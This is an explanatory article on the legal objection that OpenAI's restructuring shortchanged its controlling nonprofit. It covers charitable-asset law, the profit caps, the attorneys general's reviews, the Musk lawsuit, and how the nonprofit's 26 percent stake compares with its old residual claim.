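# The charitable-assets objection to OpenAI's restructuring

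## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the law of charitable assets

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 it raised capital through a company the charity controlled. In 2024 it planned to end that control. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law scholar, objected that the charity might receive too little for what it held and would also lose a position inside the company that money could hardly replace.

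Chan Loui is the founding executive director of the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits at UCLA's law school, and previously practised law for decades, with a focus on nonprofits and tax disputes. She set out the objection in late 2024 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She argued that while an ordinary foundation matters because of the grants it makes, OpenAI's nonprofit mattered because it sat in the middle of the corporation doing the work, and could make sure that the work was safe only from there. She said the nonprofit stood to lose "a position that is rare" rather than "a numerical amount."

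### The charity and the company beneath it

The incorporator of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), submitted to California's attorney general, includes the full text. The nonprofit's charitable purpose, which its directors are legally bound to pursue, was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology that would benefit the public. The certificate prohibits private gain. It also prohibits stock, so nobody owns the nonprofit. Under the bylaws, the directors themselves elect and remove directors.

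In April 2020 the nonprofit changed its stated purpose, which became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers, former OpenAI employees and others, centres its case on the new wording. Chan Loui quotes the older wording, from 2015, and thought that setting up a for-profit subsidiary still complied with it because the subsidiary brought in money for research. A foundation that only made research grants could probably comply with it too. The 2020 wording names an outcome, and a foundation that played no part in building AGI would find it harder to show that it was ensuring that outcome.

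The subsidiary was a departure from OpenAI's earlier plans. In 2016 OpenAI had told the US tax authority, the IRS, that it did not plan to form joint ventures with for-profit entities or play a role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. But by 2019 donors had given only about $130 million of the $1 billion hoped for, and computing costs were rising.

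In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and mostly stay out of management. The nonprofit transferred assets to the partnership. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it received in exchange a stake with a capped return, at a fair market value based on an independent valuation. This was in addition to its right to any profits left after everyone else had received their share. Employees and early investors held the other stakes. The partnership then created an operating company, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft invested. A general partner controlled by the nonprofit ran both companies. Chan Loui suspected that later investors came in through other subsidiaries, which outsiders could not see into.

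Fortune (2025) reported that investors had no voting rights over management decisions. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. The company might never make a profit and had no duty to try. Its operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

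### Five safeguards

Chan Loui picks out five features that OpenAI built in to protect the purpose:

1. The nonprofit has complete control of the company, through its board and the general partner.
2. The board must pursue the nonprofit's purpose.
3. A majority of the directors hold no equity in OpenAI.
4. Profit caps limit what investors and employees can earn, and everything above the caps goes to the nonprofit.
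5. Investors' rights to profits and intellectual property end once OpenAI reaches AGI, and the nonprofit's board decides when that has happened.

*Not for Private Gain* points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Congress much the same list in May 2023. The list therefore reflects how OpenAI promoted itself as well as how a critic describes it.

Several of these safeguards were weaker than they sound. Court documents reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire show that Microsoft gained the power to block "Major Decisions" when it invested in 2019. These included merging, dissolving or reorganising the company and paying out money to its partners. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. The nonprofit could therefore direct the company's work but could not reorganise the company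 without Microsoft. On the third safeguard, Chan Loui noted that OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity. Altman counted as independent at the time, although he ran the company and had other interests in its partners.

The AGI clause had a different weakness, since nobody agrees on when AGI has arrived, and Microsoft had an incentive to deny that it had while the nonprofit had an incentive to claim it. The clause may also no longer have been fully in effect when Chan Loui described it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Microsoft for betraying its founding mission, and lost (University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). At the trial in May 2026, his lawyer pointed out that the 2023 partnership terms had extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland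 Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

### How the caps and the residual interest worked

A profit cap limited what a given investor could earn from the company. The company could first reinvest as much of its cash as it liked, or all of it. Anything it did pay out went to the holders of capped stakes, in agreed shares. Fortune (2023) described Microsoft as taking nearly half of the returns until it reached its cap. The nonprofit's residual interest was its right to every further dollar after all the capped holders had received their full amounts.

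Figures from the trial show that, under the 2023 terms, the company had to pay out $275 billion, including $92 billion to Microsoft, before the residual interest yielded anything. The nonprofit also held a capped interest worth up to $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million value assigned to the intellectual property it had contributed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said this capped interest was about 2.2 percent of the $275 billion.

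Chan Loui had expected the nonprofit to wait much longer for residual profit. She told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment, so on $10 billion Microsoft alone could collect $1 trillion first. The published 100-fold cap did not cover Microsoft. When OpenAI (2019) announced the structure, it applied that multiple only to first-round investors, said that it negotiated the cap with each investor, and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested four months later. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported OpenAI's statement that Microsoft was not part of the first round, which included Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap.

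Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was targeting a return of $92 billion, roughly seven times its money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is less than a 100-fold cap would have allowed on the first $1 billion alone. Altman had already said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", which the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* takes to refer to new investors.

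Her error made the residual interest look more remote than it was. With the threshold above $1 trillion, she could reasonably wonder whether the nonprofit owned anything. At $275 billion there is less reason for doubt, but the threshold was going to rise. Microsoft's target was due to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have taken it from $92 billion to about $190 billion after four increases and left less for the nonprofit. A cap of seven times the investment is also loose for sums this large. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had written in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and not, in her view, terribly constraining.

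### Why a charity cannot simply sell and move on

Charitable assets are everything of value that a charity holds, including ownership and control rights. The nonprofit's certificate places the usual restrictions on them. The nonprofit's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director or any other private person. If the nonprofit dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt organisation or to a government for a public purpose.

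A charity may still exchange an asset for cash or shares if it gets fair value and keeps the proceeds devoted to its purpose. This is why OpenAI stresses the independent valuation behind the 2019 transfer.

A charity must also keep to its specific purpose. *Not for Private Gain* cites case law under which charitable contributions must serve the particular purpose for which the charity received them, so a charity for safe AGI cannot become a fund for hospitals, even if that would do good. Where a charity can no longer carry out its original purpose, courts look for the closest approximation, as Chan Loui explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025). Her objection draws on both rules, because too low a price would transfer charitable value to private investors, and the loss of the nonprofit's position could defeat its purpose even if the price were fair.

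Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the organisation they serve. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court said that those who control a charity with a limited purpose also "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not for Private Gain, an advocacy letter, argues that under this ruling any action that clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets is void, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. Whether a sale of control posed such a threat was the point in dispute.

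Shareholders can sue to enforce the duty in an ordinary company, but a charity has no shareholders, and the beneficiaries here, "all of humanity", will not sue. Delaware law therefore makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware has this role because OpenAI incorporated there, and under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself.

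California's authority comes from where the assets are. A state statute gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI notes that this responsibility extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Almost all of the nonprofit's assets were in California, according to Chan Loui. The California attorney general's authority overlaps with that of Delaware's, and the boundary is not entirely clear. A coalition that petitioned California in April 2025 argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply, and OpenAI declined to engage on that point.

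Chan Loui thought an attorney general could replace directors who failed in their duty. She was less sure about other remedies, because directors usually carry insurance and a court would struggle to unwind a finished restructuring. She did not expect much from the IRS either, since the company had apparently made no profits to tax.

### Two kinds of "public benefit" corporation

OpenAI planned to turn the company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company with shareholders who expect a return. The name misleads people because California uses a similar one, "nonprofit public benefit corporation", for charities and other organisations bound by nonprofit law.

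The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate. For OpenAI, that benefit is the nonprofit's mission. Chan Loui described the form as permission to consider the public good, and thought it was mostly good public relations. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". OpenAI's description is closer to the statute, which imposes a duty to balance. Chan Loui's is more accurate about enforcement, because the public cannot sue over that duty. Shareholders can, but their financial interest gives them a reason to favor returns over the public benefit. A charity's directors must put its purpose ahead of any investor's return, so they may not balance the two.

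### Timeline

- **September 2024:** News reports describe a plan to remove the company from the nonprofit's control.
- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI announces the plan, under which a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work.
- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI reverses course and says that the nonprofit will keep control of the PBC.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes the recapitalization, the exchange of the old profit rights for ordinary shares, after both attorneys general agree not to object.
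- **May 2026:** Luciano-Adams reports a valuation of $852 billion and an initial public offering (IPO) expected later in the year.

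## Whether giving up control could serve the mission

In a plan published on 27 December, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the company into a PBC with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the company for PBC shares, at a value determined by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff for charitable work in sectors such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would lose control of the business, but this division of roles would leave it with none.

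### OpenAI's case

The argument starts with OpenAI's need for money. Donations had fallen far short of the original goal, even including more than $100 million in cloud-computing credits and discounts. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 it was pointing to the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing in AI. It wrote that investors were willing to back it, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A capped stake is harder to value than an ordinary share, which is a claim on a fraction of whatever the company earns, because the investor has to work out who else gets paid and when.

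In a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers added an argument about competition. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI might end up with a few companies and individuals who had no charitable mission. OpenAI's charter already stated that the organisation "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society. On this view, controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind does little to help a charity whose purpose concerns AGI, and the charity might serve its purpose better by giving up control to keep the laboratory at the frontier.

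OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit could do more good with a large endowment. It said the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do anything beyond controlling the company. Chan Loui noted that the nonprofit had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the company at $157 billion two years later.

She saw some appeal in a rich, independent foundation. In her 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, she suggested that it might fund a different developer if that developer were better placed to build AGI safely, such as the company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that safety research had become expensive enough to absorb large amounts of funding. But he also thought foundations in this field struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, and that even this took years.

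The December plan proposed nothing of this kind. It gave the nonprofit no work on AI safety at all.

### The legal test for changing a purpose

A charity that wants to redirect assets it already holds to a new purpose needs a court's permission, and the state attorney general takes part in the case. Under the cy pres doctrine, as Chan Loui explained in a spring 2025 article, the court first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It looks for the closest approximation to the old purpose only if one of those conditions is met.

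In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, applied the test to the December plan. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. "Wasteful" applies when a charity has more assets than its purpose needs, and OpenAI was claiming the opposite. That leaves "impracticable", which they called ill-defined and rarely applied. They doubted that a court would accept investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints as proof, because the purpose was to protect humanity, "not to win the race to achieving AGI". They also thought the plan would fail the second step, because health care, education and science are good causes but have little to do with making AGI go well.

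As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI's position was that the test did not apply because only the nonprofit's activities were changing, and a foundation that spent its share of the profits on good works would still be benefiting humanity. She found this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but she argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had a specific one and that its main activity was overseeing how the company developed AGI. She also pointed to OpenAI's promise to put its resources behind another developer that was doing a better job, which makes little sense if the charity's purpose is to develop AGI first.

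She is right that the purpose is specific, but the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation allows more than "control from the inside". The purpose clause continues "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", and another sentence lets the nonprofit support research on safety policy and on AI's effects on society. The passages she quotes do not mention control, and a grant-maker that funded safety research and scrutinised AI developers could plausibly fit them.

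In fact Chan Loui and Horwitz allowed for this. They wrote that the nonprofit "need not serve as the parent company" if OpenAI met certain conditions:

- The nonprofit receives fair market value, including compensation for the loss of control, and enough liquid money to operate.
- More than half of its board members have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new work involves monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

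The December plan would have failed the last condition no matter how much the nonprofit was paid. This objection is narrower than the claim that nothing could replace control, and easier to defend because it does not require putting a value on the nonprofit's position.

### What Chan Loui conceded

In 2024 Chan Loui was more sympathetic to OpenAI. She agreed that it would probably have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations alone. She also thought that if investors were "in essence, revolting" and would put in no more money while the nonprofit stayed in control, the nonprofit could not pursue its purpose by keeping control, or OpenAI would keep its structure and lose to a competitor.

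She also doubted that a court would forbid the change. "I can't see them really saying, 'You must stay with this structure,'" she said. The directors were in a tough position, and restructuring was not a clear breach of their fiduciary duty. If someone sued because the terms were unfair to the nonprofit, she expected the court to redo the valuation and order the company to pay more.

By February 2025 she and Horwitz were writing that the conditions for abandoning the purpose likely did not exist. The December announcement probably explains much of the difference. In the interview she had assumed the nonprofit would keep making grants in AI research, but OpenAI then named health care, education and science instead. Her forecast about remedies may still have been correct, since a court can find that a charity has wronged its beneficiaries and settle the matter with money.

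### Did investors insist?

OpenAI's case depends on the claim that investors would not fund a company controlled by a charity, and some evidence supports it. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), the investors could ask for their money back if it did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank followed in spring 2025, with a deadline for restructuring at the end of that year. OpenAI also told California that many potential investors had declined to join its recent rounds because of its structure.

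Chan Loui wrote that missing the 2025 deadline could force OpenAI to return $20 billion, but "return" may be the wrong word. Fortune (2025) reported that only $10 billion would arrive at first, with the other $30 billion due by the end of the year, so OpenAI mostly stood to lose money it had not yet received.

OpenAI helped to create this evidence, which weakens it. The company accepted these deadlines while the nonprofit controlled it, then cited them as a reason for changing the structure. Wiblin compared the two-year clause to holding the business hostage, and asked how the nonprofit could negotiate at arm's length, as an independent seller would, under such a threat. Chan Loui agreed with his description of the nonprofit as having become too dependent on its investors to refuse them. If a charity could make its purpose "impracticable" by signing a contract that penalised it for keeping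 that purpose, the legal test would give charitable purposes very little protection.

OpenAI could answer that nobody was offering enough money on better terms. Wiblin wondered whether SoftBank or someone else would accept capped returns, and Chan Loui thought financial investors outside the technology industry might, but neither had evidence. By one estimate, the capped structure had attracted over $20 billion, even though investors were supposed to regard their stakes as donations. That was still far less than OpenAI said it now needed.

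A better test came in May 2025, when OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after all. Its letter to California ten days later still used the funding argument, but it described the obstacle as the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". That obstacle comes from the profit caps, which are separate from control because a company can sell ordinary shares to everyone while one holder keeps the right to choose the directors. Chan Loui made this point the day after the announcement, in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*. She said OpenAI could simplify the economics and still give the nonprofit outsized voting rights over how the company develops its technology.

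SoftBank did not seem to mind OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed" and that SoftBank had expected the decision, according to NBC DFW. Microsoft had not yet approved the new plan. SoftBank invested another $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after a recapitalization that left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the PBC's directors. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* put its total stake at about 11 percent.

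SoftBank's acceptance of the nonprofit's control is strong evidence that OpenAI could raise the money without ending it, at least on paper. But SoftBank might have accepted that control because it expected it to be weak. Whether it is weak depends on the October 2025 terms.

### From inquiry to reversal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published any plan. She wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that the nonprofit's beneficiaries had an interest in whether charitable property passed into private hands "without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake, but he did not promise that it would keep control.

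California followed on 6 December, when Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, asked OpenAI about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it intended to transfer them out of the nonprofit. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that he wanted answers by 8 January. Delaware disclosed its investigation in a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

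Two public appeals in April 2025 asked for different things. A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent California the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which accused OpenAI of failing to protect its assets for a charitable purpose. The coalition had given up on OpenAI's nonprofit as a guardian of those assets. According to OpenAI's reply, the coalition wanted the state to block the restructuring, value the assets properly and give them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain*, a letter whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, called for the nonprofit to stay in charge and become a better guardian of the assets. It argued that OpenAI "is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission".

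On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. In OpenAI (2025), Taylor credited conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general. Altman told employees that the change was "not a sale". OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

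The attorneys general clearly had a part in the reversal. The Delaware Department of Justice later wrote that it came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, and that Jennings had focused on the nonprofit's control, among other issues, since the start of her review. It is less clear how hard they pushed. Chan Loui told Tech Brew (2025) that she was surprised, and told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to know the cause without having been in the room.

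Other explanations rest mostly on timing. The open letter had appeared only weeks before the change. A federal judge had just allowed part of Musk's lawsuit to go to trial (Fortune, 2025). Chan Loui thought investors might have wanted certainty, and Wiblin guessed that the nonprofit's directors had finally looked at the plan closely and balked. Any of these could have contributed, but the involvement of the attorneys general is the best-supported cause, because they could block the deal and both they and OpenAI name their discussions as a reason for the change.

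In a letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers told California that the coalition was attacking a plan that no longer existed. They also denied any past wrongdoing, writing that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its capped and residual stakes in the company and that it still held them. They compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

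The lawyers quoted former employees to show how well the 2019 structure had protected the mission. Those employees, who were supporting Musk's lawsuit, had called the structure a "fundamental safeguard" and "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". If they were right, the December plan to end the nonprofit's control would have driven away some of the talent that OpenAI said it needed the money to hire. The December announcement did not mention this risk.

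### *Musk v. Altman*

OpenAI changed its plan in negotiations, so no court applied the cy pres test to it. Musk's lawsuit could have produced the closest thing to a ruling on OpenAI's purpose. It also raised the question of whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose when the attorney general has not sued.

Musk had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning the charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Donors usually have no right to police a charity. Musk argued that OpenAI had misled him and that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for the purpose he had intended. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations came without conditions. Musk had also applied to California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf,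 but California refused.

In March 2025 the judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to halt the restructuring while the case went on, but offered an early trial on part of the case. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, conceded that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the company, but compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

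On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and they found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

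The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. It remains unsettled whether a donor like Musk could have enforced the charitable purpose by suing earlier.

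The verdict shows that time limits are awkward for donors when a charity changes by stages. In 2021 the nonprofit still had full control of the company, and a donor who objected then would have been told about all the safeguards. The finding about what Musk knew does not determine what the attorneys general could do, since neither was a party to the case.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to The Decoder (2026), Gonzalez Rogers thought a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal would be hard to win.

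## What the nonprofit was owed and what it received

Even if OpenAI was free to restructure, the nonprofit had to get fair value for what it gave up. In November 2024 Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that this meant pricing the nonprofit's rights to intellectual property, its residual interest, and its control of the company. She left the calculation to investment bankers but said the figures she was hearing ranged from $37 billion, which she understood as compensation for the intellectual property, to $80 billion, about half of the company's $157 billion valuation.

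### Pricing the three assets

Intellectual property is the easiest of the three to count twice. The nonprofit had contributed intellectual property to the company in return for its capped interest, and the company's value already includes whatever it built with that property. A separate payment makes sense only for rights the nonprofit still held directly, and Chan Loui was unsure what those were.

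She found the residual interest the hardest to value because she believed investors would collect more than $1 trillion first. Wiblin suggested treating it as a small chance of a very large payout. A 1 percent chance of $100 trillion, for example, would be worth about $1 trillion. The method is sound, but the answer depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the same interest would be worth $100 billion.

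Chan Loui thought investors wouldn't be asking OpenAI to remove the caps if they expected never to reach them. OpenAI said investors wanted simpler shares, which could explain some of that pressure.

Wiblin said that buyers of a controlling stake usually pay a control premium of 20 to 40 percent, and Chan Loui had also heard 40 percent. She understood that the nonprofit's own lawyers agreed it should receive such a premium. The amount depends on whether the percentage is applied to a $37.5 billion stake, which gives $7.5 billion to $15 billion, or to the whole $157 billion company, which gives $31 billion to $63 billion.

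Calculating the control premium on the value of the whole company fits the nonprofit's position better than calculating it on the nonprofit's stake alone. The nonprofit directed the whole company, whatever its share of the profits, and the smaller base would undervalue that control just because investors were to be paid first. However, a buyer pays a premium to gain control, and Chan Loui pointed out that perhaps nobody would hold a controlling stake after the restructuring.

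Wiblin proposed imagining an auction in which Microsoft, Google and governments bid for control of OpenAI. Chan Loui found the exercise interesting but doubted that Microsoft would let such a sale happen. Microsoft's approval rights over major decisions support her doubt, and a seller who needs one bidder's consent can't expect the full auction price. Wiblin also thought the nonprofit should set its own minimum and keep control if $40 billion didn't make up for what it was losing.

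Wiblin and Chan Loui also discussed whether to value the company with or without the nonprofit in charge. If investors would pay more for a company free of the nonprofit's control, OpenAI could argue that the nonprofit's stake should be valued at the lower price. Wiblin favoured using the higher price, and Chan Loui agreed. The nonprofit's consent would make the company worth more, so a tough negotiator would have asked for part of the gain.

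### A negotiation with itself

Fair market value is supposed to come from arm's-length bargaining, but the nonprofit was bargaining with a company it controlled. Altman ran the company, sat on the nonprofit's board and, by late 2024, wanted equity, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* later reported that he was apparently not taking any. Many employees held stakes in the company, so they stood to gain if the nonprofit received less than it was owed.

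Chan Loui thought only directors with no interest in the company could approve the deal. Altman could present his case to them but had to stay out of their discussion and vote. Wiblin thought Altman should have almost nothing to do with the deal. The nonprofit had its own lawyers, but neither Chan Loui nor Wiblin knew whether it had its own valuation experts. They believed Goldman Sachs was advising OpenAI as a whole.

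The closest precedent is the conversion of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, including Blue Cross plans, into for-profit companies in the 1990s. State attorneys general made them put their charitable assets into new grant-making foundations, some of which are now among the largest in the country. Horwitz, an expert on those conversions, warns that even a couple of the large foundations should have received a lot more.

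Underpayment of a charity may become obvious only after the company has grown, when the gain already belongs to the company's shareholders. Payment in shares gives the charity some protection, because its shares also gain value if the appraisers underestimated the company, but it doesn't help if the charity's percentage was too small to begin with.

The California conversions also created foundations, such as the California Endowment, that were governed separately from the companies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). When that article appeared, all but one of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were also directors of the company.

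### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake in the company. Reports had suggested that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit $30 billion to $40 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui said the bid set "kind of a floor". OpenAI had announced that it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest. She therefore thought that the directors had to consider outside offers and explain why they preferred their own plan, but that they could turn down the highest price.

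Altman refused the bid on social media within hours. Chan Loui called this a slip, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. Days later, Taylor announced that the board had unanimously rejected the bid. He said OpenAI was not for sale and described the offer as an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition.

"Not for sale" is a weak answer to Chan Loui's point, because OpenAI itself was proposing that the nonprofit exchange its interest and give up control. The objection to Musk as the bidder is stronger, because he owned a rival laboratory, xAI, and directors may weigh a sale's effect on the charity's purpose as well as the price. Chan Loui expected that Musk might ask to appoint most of the nonprofit's board. She and Wiblin thought he could answer that concern by nominating respected AI experts with no financial interest.

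Musk's bid made a price of $30 billion to $40 billion hard to defend, but it can't establish a fair price. Musk had not said whether he was offering cash, and Chan Loui said most people saw the bid as a tactic to raise OpenAI's price. The bid was 62 percent of the company's October 2024 valuation, but 37 percent of the $260 billion valuation at which SoftBank was reportedly considering investing.

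### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI's figure for the nonprofit's stake rose during 2025. In September, Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) put the planned stake at more than $100 billion. When the recapitalization closed on 28 October, the nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC's shares, worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates that the $30 billion under discussion in January would have been a stake of between 9 and 19 percent.

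The final sum is well above the range Chan Loui reported in 2024, mostly because the company's valuation had more than tripled, to about $500 billion. As a share of the company, that range ran from 24 percent ($37 billion of $157 billion) to 51 percent, so the nonprofit's 26 percent is near the bottom.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the company reaches a milestone. OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". Not For Private Gain takes this to mean a tenfold rise at any time within the 15 years, which would be easier to meet. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. If the company issued no new shares in the meantime, a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion.

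Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to research, intellectual property, AI models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. This access partly covers the intellectual property on Chan Loui's list.

To check the price, Delaware hired an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, and its Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among its aims. The department's announcement included no valuation from Moelis. California's agreement not to object relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and its attorney general stated that he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations. Delaware's review is therefore better evidence that the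 price was fair, but outsiders can't check the result.

### Old claim against new shares

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he wrote that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion.

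The table illustrates how the two claims compare, but it can't be exact because OpenAI has not disclosed all the caps. It leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's small capped interest, any new shares and the timing of payments. The $275 billion column uses the 2023 threshold, which was due to grow and doesn't cover later investors, so the last column uses Chan Loui's $1 trillion as a high case.

| Total value of the company | 26 percent of the shares | Old residual, after $275 billion | Old residual, after $1 trillion |
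|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $52 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $225 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $725 billion | nothing |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9 trillion |

If capped holders had to receive $1 trillion first, the shares are better for the nonprofit as long as the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If they had to receive $275 billion first, the shares are better only below about $370 billion, which is less than the company was worth when the deal closed.

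The nonprofit exchanged a claim that paid only if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale for one that pays something in almost any outcome. Most charities would be wise to make that trade. But the nonprofit now gets less if AGI creates extraordinary wealth, and OpenAI had justified its caps by saying that most of that wealth would go to humanity.

Transformer reports that OpenAI answered Mowshowitz by pointing to the warrant. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's holding from 26 to 90 percent to match the old residual. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the nonprofit's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. On those figures, the warrant adds about a fifth to the value of the stake, which suggests a far smaller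 increase than the old residual would require.

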